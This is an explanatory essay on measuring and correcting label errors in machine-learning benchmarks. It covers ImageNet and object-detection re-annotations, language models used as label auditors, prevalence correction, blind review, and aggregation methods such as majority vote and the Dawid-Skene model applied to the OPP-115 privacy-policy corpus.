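The most thorough way to measure mistakes is to label everything again. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel ImageNet, gave them related classes in groups so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind, and had them draw a box around every object that a person would notice at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs contained objects from several classes, and 3.8% contained no object from any class. One reason for these problems is that the original label usually came from the search query that had retrieved the photograph.

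The new annotation also needed repeated revision. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. ReaL, an older re-annotation of ImageNet, instead asked people to accept or reject classes that models had proposed. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) scored both re-annotations in a similar way and found that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to Volkov and colleagues. The two re-annotations agree on whether the original label is correct for only 86% of photographs.

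Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four image collections used for object detection, the task of finding and drawing a box around every object of certain classes. Crowd workers marked possible objects in three passes and drew boxes around them, and then at least eleven people classified each one. To compare the old and new annotations, experts searched a sample of 500 or 600 images per collection for missing objects and checked the classes of randomly chosen objects.

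| Collection | Objects missing, original | Objects missing, new | Wrong class, original | Wrong class, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 3.5% |

The annotators missed far more objects than they misclassified. The new procedure at least halved the number of missed objects, but any change in the number of misclassified objects was within the margin of error.

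Not all the missing objects are mistakes. Some are in regions that KITTI's makers had marked as "don't care", where the experts counted objects anyway, and many others are tiny or doubtful. Compared with the new annotation, KITTI's original lacks boxes equal to 57.4% of the original total. That figure falls to 2.4% if we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which at least 80% of annotators agreed. For COCO, the same restriction lowers the figure from 44.1% to 7.3%.

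Earlier estimates came from audits that reviewed only suspect labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used software to flag suspect labels in ten widely used test sets and had crowd workers check them. It estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum and colleagues, 2024) used several language models to flag labels in four text collections and found errors in 6% to 21% of labels, depending on the collection.

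The full re-annotation of ImageNet found about twice as many errors as the 2021 audit. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an error. The audit also checked only the labels that its software flagged, so it couldn't count the wrong labels that the software missed.

### Benchmarks built from ImageNet

Many newer test sets use ImageNet's classes with other pictures, such as sketches or unusual photographs. Volkov and colleagues estimated the error rates of six of these derived benchmarks without re-annotating them. They kept only the images for which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, predicted the same class. The shared prediction differed from ImageNet's corrected labels for 2% to 5% of images, depending on which classes they included, and from the derived benchmarks' own labels for 5% to 15%. The second rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times the first, and Volkov and colleagues conclude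 that annotation errors are that much more common in derived benchmarks than in ImageNet.

The calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because the two rates measure different things. The ImageNet rate is how often both models make the same error, while the rate for a derived benchmark combines shared model errors with wrong labels. The ratio leaves out ImageNet's own rate of wrong labels, which is about 12%.

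Subtracting one rate from the other is more informative. For ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an older classifier got wrong, the rates were 14.80% and 2.57%. Applying the difference of 12.23% to the 3,541 images on which the models agreed gives at least 433 wrong labels, or 5.8% of the benchmark's 7,500 images. (The ratio of the two rates is also 5.8, by coincidence.) The same method gives minimums of 1.5% to 5.6% for the other five benchmarks. True rates could be much higher, but these figures don't show that any of the six is worse than ImageNet. Even the minimums assume that the two models share errors no more often on the new pictures, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A because its makers chose pictures that confuse classifiers.

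Guo checked ImageNet-A more directly. One annotator labelled 200 of its photographs without seeing any model's answer, and could decide on 140 of them. Of those, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), about the same as in ImageNet. The error rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 undecided photographs have wrong labels. ImageNet-A had the highest ratio in the earlier estimate, but this check found no measurable excess of errors. After the classifier had been used to filter the photographs, people selected clear ones of single objects, which probably removed many wrong labels.

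ImageNet-Hard had a much higher rate of label errors. It was built from images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, failed to classify correctly in any of 324 differently cropped versions. About half the images came from ImageNet, so Guo could look up their corrected labels, and 32% of those images had no correct label in the benchmark's key. The filter kept mislabeled images as well as difficult ones, because a classifier can be marked wrong on either.

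### Models as detectors of wrong labels

What spoils a benchmark of "hard" images can help an auditor, because the images that models get wrong are a good place to look for wrong labels. Guo tested how good, using 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. Three quantities matter:

- π, the share of wrong labels in the whole collection (here 11.1%)
- f, the share of images that the filter keeps
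- c, the share of all wrongly labelled images that the filter keeps

The share of wrong labels among the kept images is then πc / f. Guo reports this share and f, so we can work out c, the fraction of all the mistakes that an auditor could find by checking the kept images.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
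| One classifier, ResNet-50, gets them wrong | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| All 66 classifiers get them wrong | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

An auditor who reviewed only the images that all 66 classifiers missed would find a mistake in three out of five, but would never see about four fifths of the mistakes in the collection. Reviewing the images that the single classifier missed would uncover three times as many mistakes, but the auditor would have to check more than six times as many images.

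Finding missing objects is harder. Penquitt and colleagues used their new annotations to test methods that flag errors in object detection data. Reviewing every object that a detector reports but the labels lack would uncover at least 98% of the errors, but only 0.4% to 2% of the reviews would find an error. Ranking the reports by the detector's confidence score and reviewing only those above a cut-off worked much better. With the best cut-off, 38% of the flags in COCO were real errors, and they covered 51% of all errors. In KITTI, the figures were 57% and 62%. Three methods built specifically to find label errors had lower F1 scores than this ranking on all four datasets. Researchers had mostly tested such methods on errors they had planted themselves, which are evidently easier to spot than real ones.

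A language model can audit text by answering the annotators' questions itself. In the PDPL study, GPT-5 and the researchers gave different answers to 66 of 364 questions. Only four of these differences came from human mistakes and two from mistakes by GPT-5. In the other 60, one side read the question or the policy more strictly. Of those, 31 were about whether a policy grants a right to a copy "in a readable and clear format", as the Saudi rules do. The researchers accepted policies that promised a copy without these words, and GPT-5 didn't. Agreeing beforehand on how to treat the phrase would have removed nearly half of the auditors' workload.

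A model used this way therefore needs the same instructions as the annotators. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark factual errors in short texts and compared the results with their own reference labels. Without the detailed guidelines, F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old, and newer ones may need less guidance. Across three tasks, they also found that models agreed only moderately with people but made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers. If both are wrong about equally often, a disagreement is a reason to recheck the label, but it doesn't establish who is right.

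### One-sided audits

Pietroń and colleagues reviewed disagreements between models and crowd workers in a sample of 200 UKP sentences about the minimum wage. GPT-4o disagreed with the crowd workers' label 31 times, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did so 35 times. The model was right and the label wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 supposed errors (41.9%) and 10 of o3-mini's 35 (28.6%). Both the label and the model's answer were wrong in one further case for GPT-4o and four for o3-mini.

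Crediting the models with these answers would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91% and o3-mini's from 82.5% to 87.5%. Pietroń and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are this accurate, because nobody checked the labels that the models had matched. If such a label is wrong, the model's answer is also wrong but was scored as correct.

A larger example shows the effect. Suppose a model matches the label on 850 of 1,000 items. Auditors review the 150 mismatches and find that the model was right on 60 of them. Its accuracy appears to be

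(850 + 60) / 1,000 = 91%

Now suppose that 30 of the 850 matching labels are also wrong. The true accuracy is

(850 − 30 + 60) / 1,000 = 88%

The audit corrected only the errors that hurt the model's score and left those that helped it. Correcting the rest removes half of the apparent six-point gain, even though only 3.5% of the matching labels were wrong. If 7% had been wrong, nearly all of the gain would disappear, and the original score of 85% would have been about right.

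Guo's figures for ImageNet suggest that models match wrong labels more often than Pietroń and colleagues suspect. Pietroń and colleagues think such matches are very rare, since items on which people and models agree are probably easier. In ImageNet, about 63% of the wrong labels are on images where ResNet-50 disagrees with the label, so about 37% are on images where it matches. These make up roughly 5.5% of all its matches. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's training labels, so it may repeat the labellers' habits, and GPT-4o is less likely to do this on UKP. But if 5.5% of GPT-4o's 169 matching labels were wrong, its corrected accuracy would be about 86.5% instead of 91%.

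Giano and colleagues overlook this problem when they call their models' scores a lower bound on true ability. They inspected only cases where the models and the labels differed. If a photograph's label was wrong and the model repeated it, the answer would have counted as correct, so the true score could be higher or lower than the reported one.

Auditors can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of the matching labels. In the example, they might check 150 of the 850 and find five wrong, which suggests about 28 wrong labels among all 850 and an accuracy of about 88%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 64 wrong labels, or from roughly 90% down to 85% accuracy. To narrow the range, they would need to review more matching labels, since they have already reviewed every mismatch.

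### Correcting for the auditor's own errors

Auditors miss some wrong labels and flag some correct ones, so the share of labels they flag isn't the share that are wrong. If we know how often they make each kind of error, we can correct for it. The calculation uses three quantities:

- q, the share of all labels that the auditor flags as wrong
- TPR (true positive rate), the share of wrong labels that the auditor flags, which is the auditor's recall
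- FPR (false positive rate), the share of correct labels that the auditor flags by mistake

If a share π of the labels is wrong, the flags consist of π × TPR justified ones and (1 − π) × FPR unjustified ones:

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives the *prevalence correction*, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

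If an auditor flags 12% of labels, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05, the estimated label error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 labels, about 93 would be wrong. The auditor would flag about 75 of those and about 45 correct labels, for 120 flags in total, and would miss 18 or 19 wrong labels.

The estimate is sensitive to the FPR because most labels are correct. If the FPR were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the estimate would fall from 9.3% to 5.6%. The auditor's error rates must therefore be measured on labels that resemble the ones under audit and whose correctness is already known.

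Guo shows how much the second condition matters. Guo had two language models that can read images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge whether labels were wrong, and flagged a label only if both rejected it. Guo first tested them on four sets of ImageNet photographs with known corrections. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Photographs | Labels actually wrong | Flagged | Precision | TPR (recall) | FPR |
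|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.0% | 7.5% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Eight classifiers all fail | 50.7% | 40.3% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Chosen by ImageNet-Hard's rule | 49.0% | 39.3% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Sample of ImageNet-Hard itself | 32% | 17% | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The two models missed between a quarter and three fifths of the wrong labels, depending on the photographs. They also flagged 30.5% of a sample of the images that ImageNet-Hard had taken from other sources, such as sketches. The corrected estimate of the share of wrong labels in that sample is 32% with the error rates in the second row and 72% with those in the last row. We can't tell from the flags alone which row applies to sketches.

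Guo therefore had a person label 200 of these images too. This annotator judged 41% of the labels on the 143 decidable images to be wrong. On test images with known answers, the same person had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and flagged no correct ones, so the TPR was 10/14 and the FPR was 0. The correction gives 0.41 / 0.71, or about 57%, but the confidence interval runs from 40% to 90% because the TPR was estimated from only 14 cases. Some of the labels judged wrong may also be correct, but for objects that nobody could recognise in the picture.

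On ImageNet-A the correction failed altogether. The two models flagged only 4.0% of the labels. Correcting that figure with the error rates for random photographs gives an estimate of 3%. With the other three sets of rates, q is smaller than the FPR and the estimate is negative, so those rates can't apply. The human annotator confirmed this, finding 10% of the labels wrong. The models had flagged only one of those labels, a recall of 0.07. An auditor who relied on the models and their tested error rates would have concluded that ImageNet-A had almost no mistakes.

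### Blind second review

Knowing which answer came from a human and which from a model can affect how an auditor judges them. Auditors who expect the model to be right may find reasons to agree with it, and researchers who made the original labels may defend them.

People also tend to accept an answer that is proposed to them. Penquitt and colleagues normally showed crowd workers a proposed class for each object, but had some objects classified without one to measure the effect. For kitchen objects in COCO, the share of workers choosing the proposed class was 16.8 percentage points higher when they saw it. The difference was 7 points for Pascal VOC, and there was no such effect for KITTI, perhaps because people rarely hesitate over whether something is a car. A statistical correction reduced the effect for kitchen objects to about 7 points. An auditor who asks "Is this label correct?" invites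 the same bias, and will probably find fewer mistakes than one who asks for a fresh label and compares it with the original.

Tang and colleagues designed their check to avoid both problems. A first evaluator labelled statements from privacy policies without seeing GPT-5.1's labels. Where the labels differed, a second evaluator saw both versions, without knowing which came from the model, and chose the more accurate one. The table covers some of the seventeen fields tested.

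| What the label records | First evaluator agreed with the model | Second evaluator preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of user right | 80 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| Kind of data handling | 80 of 100 | 15 of 20 |
| Whether the statement is a denial | 389 of 400 | 10 of 11 |
| Whether the data it covers are unclear | 268 of 400 | 82 of 132 |
| Whether it covers all data | 297 of 400 | 53 of 103 |
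| Purpose of sharing | 52 of 100 | 30 of 48 |
| Specific type of data | 65 of 100 | 15 of 35 |

The model won by a statistically significant margin in the first four rows, and the human evaluator did not do so in any field. With seventeen tests at the 5% level, about one would reach significance by chance, so the barely significant result for data handling is weak evidence. The overall pattern is still good evidence that GPT-5.1 labelled these statements at least as accurately as a trained person working alone.

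The design has weaknesses that blinding can't fix. Both evaluators co-wrote the study, so they may have shared an understanding of the categories that other experts would not. Nobody reviewed the labels on which the first evaluator and the model agreed. The test also included only statements the model had extracted, so the evaluators could not find statements it had missed, even though omissions are one of the most common mistakes in this kind of data.

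### Mistake or minority reading

Only the PDPL study had the original annotators review their own answers and decide which to withdraw. The other audits counted labels that somebody else rejected, which may include readings that the annotators would have defended. This makes no difference for the suspension bridge, since whoever labelled it a pier would surely withdraw the label, but it matters for the two campfire photographs. If one crowd worker labelled both, at least one of the labels was probably a slip, whereas if a different worker labelled each, both may have had a settled idea of what "on fire" means and might defend it.

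Models' failures don't separate mistakes from reasonable disagreements either. Guo also examined VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each with answers from ten people. The most common answer is the official one, and Guo called it disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. Answers were disputed for 19% of all questions, but for 66% of those that six models all failed. The formula Guo had fitted to wrong labels in ImageNet predicted the shares of disputed answers with an average error of only 1.6 percentage points. So an audit that starts from models' failures will find reasonable disagreements about as readily as mistakes, and auditors who "correct" everything they dislike will remove both.

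Some of the corrections described above may have done so. GPT-4o often gained its extra points on UKP by answering "no argument" where the crowd workers had picked a side, and Pietroń and colleagues agreed that the sentence alone didn't show which side its author was on. But a crowd worker who knew the debate and recognised a familiar talking point could reasonably insist on the original label, so the correction in effect adds a rule against using background knowledge.

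Saudi law determines some of the answers in the PDPL study. In six cases, GPT-5 assumed that a right to "access" or "portability" of personal data included a right to a copy. The right of access does include a copy under the GDPR, the European data protection law, but the Saudi rules treat access and obtaining a copy as separate rights, so the researchers kept their stricter answers. An auditor who didn't know which law the labels referred to could have wrongly changed all six.

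Forcing evaluators to choose between two labels hides cases where both are defensible or neither is. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the second evaluator sided with the model in 53 of 103 disputes over whether a statement covers all data. The two sides may have been wrong equally often, or both labels may have been acceptable and the choice nearly random. Tang and colleagues give an example that fits the second explanation, in which a company shares data to measure the success of its advertising campaigns. An annotator could file that under advertising, analytics or both. Letting evaluators also answer "both are defensible" or "neither" would show how many disputes were of this kind.

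It also helps to have auditors give reasons, by naming the sentence an annotator overlooked or the fact that rules out a label. This is easy for the bicycle accidents and the sidewinder, and much harder for the campfires. *VariErr NLI* asked the annotators themselves for reasons, which is no longer practical for a collection as old as OPP-115, but auditors can still look at the words its students highlighted. If only one student marked Data Retention and the highlighted words state how long the company keeps data, the other two most likely overlooked the sentence. If only one marked First Party and the highlighted words are "You can delete cookies using your browser settings", that is a minority reading, and checking the text again won't show that it is wrong.

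## Turning several annotators' labels into one

When only one of three students applies the label Data Retention, the benchmark's makers have to decide whether the answer key should include it. Few reread every such case, and most instead rely on *aggregation*, a fixed rule that combines several annotators' labels into one key.

Take an invented segment from a shop's privacy policy: "We ask for your email address when you register and keep it while your account is open. We share it with partners who send offers, which you can decline in your settings." Suppose three students label it like this:

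- Student A: First Party, Third Party
- Student B: First Party, User Choice
- Student C: First Party, Third Party, User Choice, Data Retention

| Rule | A category enters the key if | Key for this segment |
|---|---|---|
| Union | at least one student marked it | First Party, Third Party, User Choice, Data Retention |
| Majority vote | at least two students marked it | First Party, Third Party, User Choice |
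| Full agreement | all three students marked it | First Party |

A system that returns First Party, Third Party and User Choice has an F1 of 0.86 against the union, 1.0 against the majority vote and 0.50 against full agreement.

The union gives the correct label for this segment, because the text says how long the shop keeps the address and students A and B missed it. In other segments, the union would add every mistaken mark to the answer key. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 segments belong to a category, and each student, independently of the other students, notices 70% of those 50 and wrongly marks 2% of the rest.

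| Rule | Correct labels in the key (of 50) | Wrong labels in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 49 | 56 |
| Majority vote | 39 | 1 |
| Full agreement | 17 | 0 |

Majority vote is the best compromise in this example, but it still loses 11 of the 50 segments. If each student noticed only 40% of the segments, as might happen with half-sentences on retention, majority vote would keep about 18.

### Label sets that nobody chose

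The majority key for the shop's segment is another combination that no student chose, though it is closer to the text than A's or B's labels. Counting votes separately for each category can also produce an empty key. If three students each marked just one category for the sentence about linking a Facebook account, and all three chose differently, no category would get two votes. The key would then list no categories, although every student had found something to label.

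Majority voting preserves some patterns in the students' labels. If every student who marks Third Party also marks First Party, any item labelled Third Party in the majority key will also be labelled First Party, because the two students who voted for Third Party also voted for First Party. Patterns that involve three or more categories, such as "at least one label" or "no more than two", may not hold in the majority key.

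Endriss and Fernández treat merging annotations as a problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual votes into a group decision, and propose several alternatives to majority vote. One way to avoid a combination of labels that no student chose is to pick the student whose whole set is closest to the other two. By Jaccard distance, C's set is 0.5 away from each of the others, while A's and B's sets are 0.67 apart. The key would therefore use C's set, including Data Retention.

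### Adjudication

A benchmark maker can also ask an expert to settle each dispute. An expert who read the shop's segment would find the retention statement and add the label, however few students had marked it. But if the text is ambiguous, the expert's label is just another interpretation, used in place of the students' three.

Brackin labelled 123 privacy policies with three language models and adjudicated about 280 disputes himself, turning his decisions into eight written rules for the boundaries between categories. An adjudicator who knows the hoped-for result may lean towards it, so Brackin recorded the direction of some of his decisions. Of these, 35 went to categories that could support his thesis and 56 to categories that could not. This is somewhat reassuring, but the recorded decisions cover only about a third of the disputes.

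Discussion among experts doesn't always lead to agreement either. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) cites a study in which experts identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed on more than half of the cases, and some disagreement remained after structured group deliberation. Most researchers choose majority vote, which Cabitza and colleagues describe as the fastest and cheapest method, but they object that the result may represent hardly anyone. When 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. The majority may still be right, since a group can be more accurate than each of its members, but a system that matches the majority labels perfectly does not reproduce the judgments of any one radiologist.

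### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) works out when this gives the same answers as the best possible rule, which takes everyone's error rates into account. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally common, and each annotator is equally reliable on both. If two of them are each right 70% of the time, the odds that either one is right are 7 to 3, and when they agree, their combined odds are 49 to 9. The third annotator should override them only if right more than about 84% of the time.

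Nobody knows these error rates in advance. With the true labels we could count each annotator's errors, and with the error rates we could infer the true labels, but at the start we have neither. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, in which doctors' accounts of the same patient may conflict. Their model estimates both together. It uses these quantities:

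- π(k), the share of items whose true label is k
- θ_j(k, l), the probability that annotator j gives the label l to an item whose true label is k
- y_ij, the label that annotator j gave to item i
- q_i(k), the estimated probability that the true label of item i is k

Starting from a rough guess, such as each label's share of the votes, the method alternates between two steps. The *expectation step* estimates the true labels from the current error rates:

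q_i(k) = π(k) × ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m [π(m) × ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij)]

The numerator is the probability that an item has the true label k and receives exactly these votes. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible label m, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The *maximisation step* then updates the error rates and label shares, counting each item in proportion to its probabilities:

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of q_i(k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all items that j labelled)

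π(k) = (sum of q_i(k) over all items) / (number of items)

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. For a multi-label task such as OPP-115, the simplest approach is to run the model separately for each category, with "yes" and "no" as the labels.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of the expectation step. In yes-or-no form, 20% of items are truly "yes", and the annotators have these rates:

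| Annotator | Says yes when the truth is yes | Says yes when the truth is no | Vote on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | yes |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | no |

For "yes", the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For "no", it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11, although two of the three annotators voted for it. Annotators 1 and 2 often say "yes" when the true label is "no", while annotator 3 rarely misses a true "yes". Even if "yes" and "no" were equally common, the probability of "no" would be 0.66.

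For the maximisation step, suppose the data contain only this item and three others, and their probabilities of "yes" are 0.11, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.04, which add up to 1.70. Annotator 1 said yes to the first two items, so the new estimate of how often annotator 1 recognises a true "yes" is (0.11 + 0.95) / 1.70 = 0.62, down from 0.75. The estimated share of true "yes" items becomes 1.70 / 4, or about 0.43. The next expectation step uses these new values. The estimates are unstable with only four items, but become steadier with thousands.

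The Dawid-Skene model can recover more true labels than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the two on simulated data with three labels per item. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators, majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When two of the twelve annotators did worse than chance and errors depended on the true class, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%. Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on real data by asking up to 25 crowd workers per sentence which sense of a word it used. This cost less than half as much as using trained annotators. For most sentences, the model gave one sense a very high probability, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. However, these probabilities are reliable only to the extent that the model's assumptions hold.

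*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews these assumptions. The model assumes that every item has one true label and that, given this label, annotators err independently. It also gives each annotator the same error rates on every item, so it treats a vague paragraph about affiliates as no harder to label than a plain one about email addresses. Later models add a difficulty term for each item, which means more parameters to estimate. The procedure may also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters.

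The model has little data to learn from for rare categories. Only about forty segments in OPP-115 concern Do Not Track, and three of the ten students read each of them, so the average student saw about twelve. Running the model once per category also ignores the links between categories. *Multi-Label Annotation Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Wei, Zeng and Yin, 2017) therefore estimates annotators' reliability jointly with which labels tend to occur together. For example, if paragraphs about cookies usually carry both First Party and User Choice, a vote for one can make the other more plausible.

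### When annotators share a misreading

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) says this assumption essentially requires errors to come from slips or inattention, not from biases related to the content of the text. The model therefore handles mistakes such as a wrong click better than ambiguity, because a phrase like "share your PIN" can mislead all three students in the same way.

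Suppose three annotators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common, and all answer yes to one of them. If they err independently, the probability that "yes" is correct is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, their three votes contain no more information than one, and the probability is only 80%. With ten annotators who always make the same mistakes, it would still be 80%, but the formula for independent errors would give more than 99.999%.

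The model would also misestimate the students' accuracy. Say a fourth student joins them who is right 95% of the time and doesn't share their misreadings. This student agrees with the other three on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of questions. Because the three always agree, Dawid-Skene would treat their shared answer as the truth and estimate their accuracy at 100%. The fourth student, who is the most accurate, would get the lowest estimate, 77%. An annotator who consistently follows a defensible minority reading can be underrated in the same way, because the model allows only one correct answer per question.

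Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a three-annotator case in which a rule that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near-certainty, even though it uses the correct error rates. They also prove that in some situations such a rule keeps making errors however many annotators are added. Their alternative adds a term for each pair of annotators, which lets it discount votes from those who tend to vote alike. It did better than the older methods on three datasets labelled by six language models. But it needs variation in the votes, and there is none if all the annotators share a misreading.

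Language models share many errors, partly because they learn from similar texts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of this gap probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote, and nobody could have identified the best model without the answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on 14.1% of all questions.

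### How OPP-115 merged its annotations

Wilson and colleagues used majority vote to label whole segments. The detailed data practices were harder to merge because the researchers first had to work out which students' marks referred to the same statement. A paragraph might contain three separate collection practices, and each student might have marked a different two.

Wilson and colleagues merged practices only if they came from different students and belonged to the same category and segment. They scored every possible combination by how much the highlighted words overlapped, adjusting for the length of the highlights, and discarded combinations below a threshold. They merged the rest in order of score, taking combinations from all three students before those from two. The published corpus comes in three versions, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A higher threshold allows fewer merges,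 so more near-duplicates remain. Unmerged practices stayed in the data, so the detailed version keeps much of what the majority key leaves out.

Each merged practice also needed a single value for every attribute, such as the purpose of collection. The researchers took the majority value where there was one and otherwise entered "Unspecified", which happened in about a third of merges. A student who chose "Unspecified" was reporting that the policy was vague, but after merging, the same value can also mean that one student chose advertising and another analytics, each believing that the policy did name a purpose. Counting the "Unspecified" values will therefore overestimate how vague companies are.

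The merged highlights have a similar problem. Each starts at the first word that any student highlighted and ends at the last, so it can include text that none of them selected.

### How the choice of key changes a classifier's score

Wang and colleagues tested how much the aggregation rule affects measured performance. They divided OPP-115 into 13,209 sentences and treated each category as a separate yes-or-no task. They trained two traditional classifiers (a support vector machine and Naive Bayes) and two neural networks (BiLSTM and BERT). For each key they used *ten-fold cross-validation*, which splits the sentences into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

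The keys came from single annotators, pairs who agreed, all three in agreement, majority vote and the union. Wang and colleagues called the three readers of each text A, B and C in order of their ID numbers, so "A" stands for different students in different policies. The single-annotator results therefore can't show how well a classifier learns one person's reading.

Scores rose as agreement among annotators increased, for nearly all categories and classifiers. For Other, F1 rose from 0.82 with single annotators to 0.91 with full agreement. Precision and recall rose by 7 and 8 points for First Party, and by about 5 and 4 points for Third Party. For User Choice and for International and Specific Audiences, agreement between two students worked as well as agreement among all three. Majority vote beat the union on every measure for every category and classifier. Wang and colleagues report that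 results varied by no more than 0.02 between classifiers, but by 0.03 to 0.06 between answer keys. A researcher could therefore gain more by choosing a stricter answer key than by replacing Naive Bayes with BERT.

A stricter key changes which sentences count as "yes", so these gains don't show that the classifiers improved or that the labels became more accurate. Suppose all three students marked 100 sentences, only two marked another 60, and only one marked a further 60. A classifier flags 95 of the first group, 36 of the second and 18 of the third, plus 10 sentences that nobody marked, for 159 in total.

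| Key | Sentences that count as yes | Correct flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 220 | 149 | 0.79 |
| Majority vote | 160 | 131 | 0.82 |
| Full agreement, disputed sentences count as no | 100 | 95 | 0.73 |
| Full agreement, disputed sentences removed | 100 | 95 | 0.93 |

The classifier's output is the same in every row, but its score falls in the third row because 54 of the sentences it flagged now count as "no". Wang and colleagues write that requiring full agreement left fewer sentences in the target class, which suggests that they also counted disputed sentences as "no". Yet their scores rose, probably because they trained new classifiers for each key. Those classifiers could learn to flag only sentences with obvious wording, which would raise their scores when the test used the same key. To separate the effect of the training key from that of the test key, researchers could train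 classifiers on each key and test them all against one common key.

Requiring full agreement may even make the labels less accurate. If only student C notices that the shop keeps email addresses while an account is open, the strict key labels the sentence as not about retention. A classifier that makes the same mistake as the other two students is then marked correct.

The results for rare categories mean very little. The three students fully agreed on only 6 sentences about Do Not Track, 39 about Data Retention and 63 about Policy Change. With only 6 Do Not Track sentences spread over ten test parts, at least four parts contain none. A classifier that never assigned the Do Not Track label would be right 99.95% of the time.

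Wang and colleagues propose measuring how much disagreement matters by reporting the difference between the scores under full agreement and under the union. They recommend this over kappa, which was a poor guide to the F1 scores in their data. The difference is a useful warning that a result depends on the key. But it mixes the effect of disagreement with the effect of having fewer positive sentences, so we can't use it to determine how many labels are wrong.

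### Leaving out disputed items

Some benchmark makers remove disputed items, which can raise scores. On OPP-115, for example, Brackin found 81.3% accuracy on unanimous segments and 57.7% on disputed ones. The labels he tested came from a majority vote of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which all worked from the same instructions.

The overall score depends on the share of segments that are disputed, which by the earlier estimate could be from about 28% to 75%. If 28% are disputed, overall accuracy would be 0.72 × 81.3 + 0.28 × 57.7, or about 75%. If 75% are disputed, it would be about 64%. Removing the disputed segments would raise the score to 81.3% in either case, a gain of roughly 7 to 18 points with no change to the models.

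Agreement among the models doesn't show how much of the gap comes from their own errors. The three models agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.858) much more than their majority label agreed with the students' key (kappa of 0.629). Brackin attributes the models' agreement to clear instructions and a manageable task, and warns against treating it as independent expert judgement.

Removing disputed items can also change which system looks better. Suppose system A is right on 90% of unanimous items and 50% of disputed items, while system B is right on 86% of unanimous items and 66% of disputed items. If half the items are disputed, B scores higher overall, 76% to 70%. If the disputed items are removed, A scores higher, 90% to 86%.

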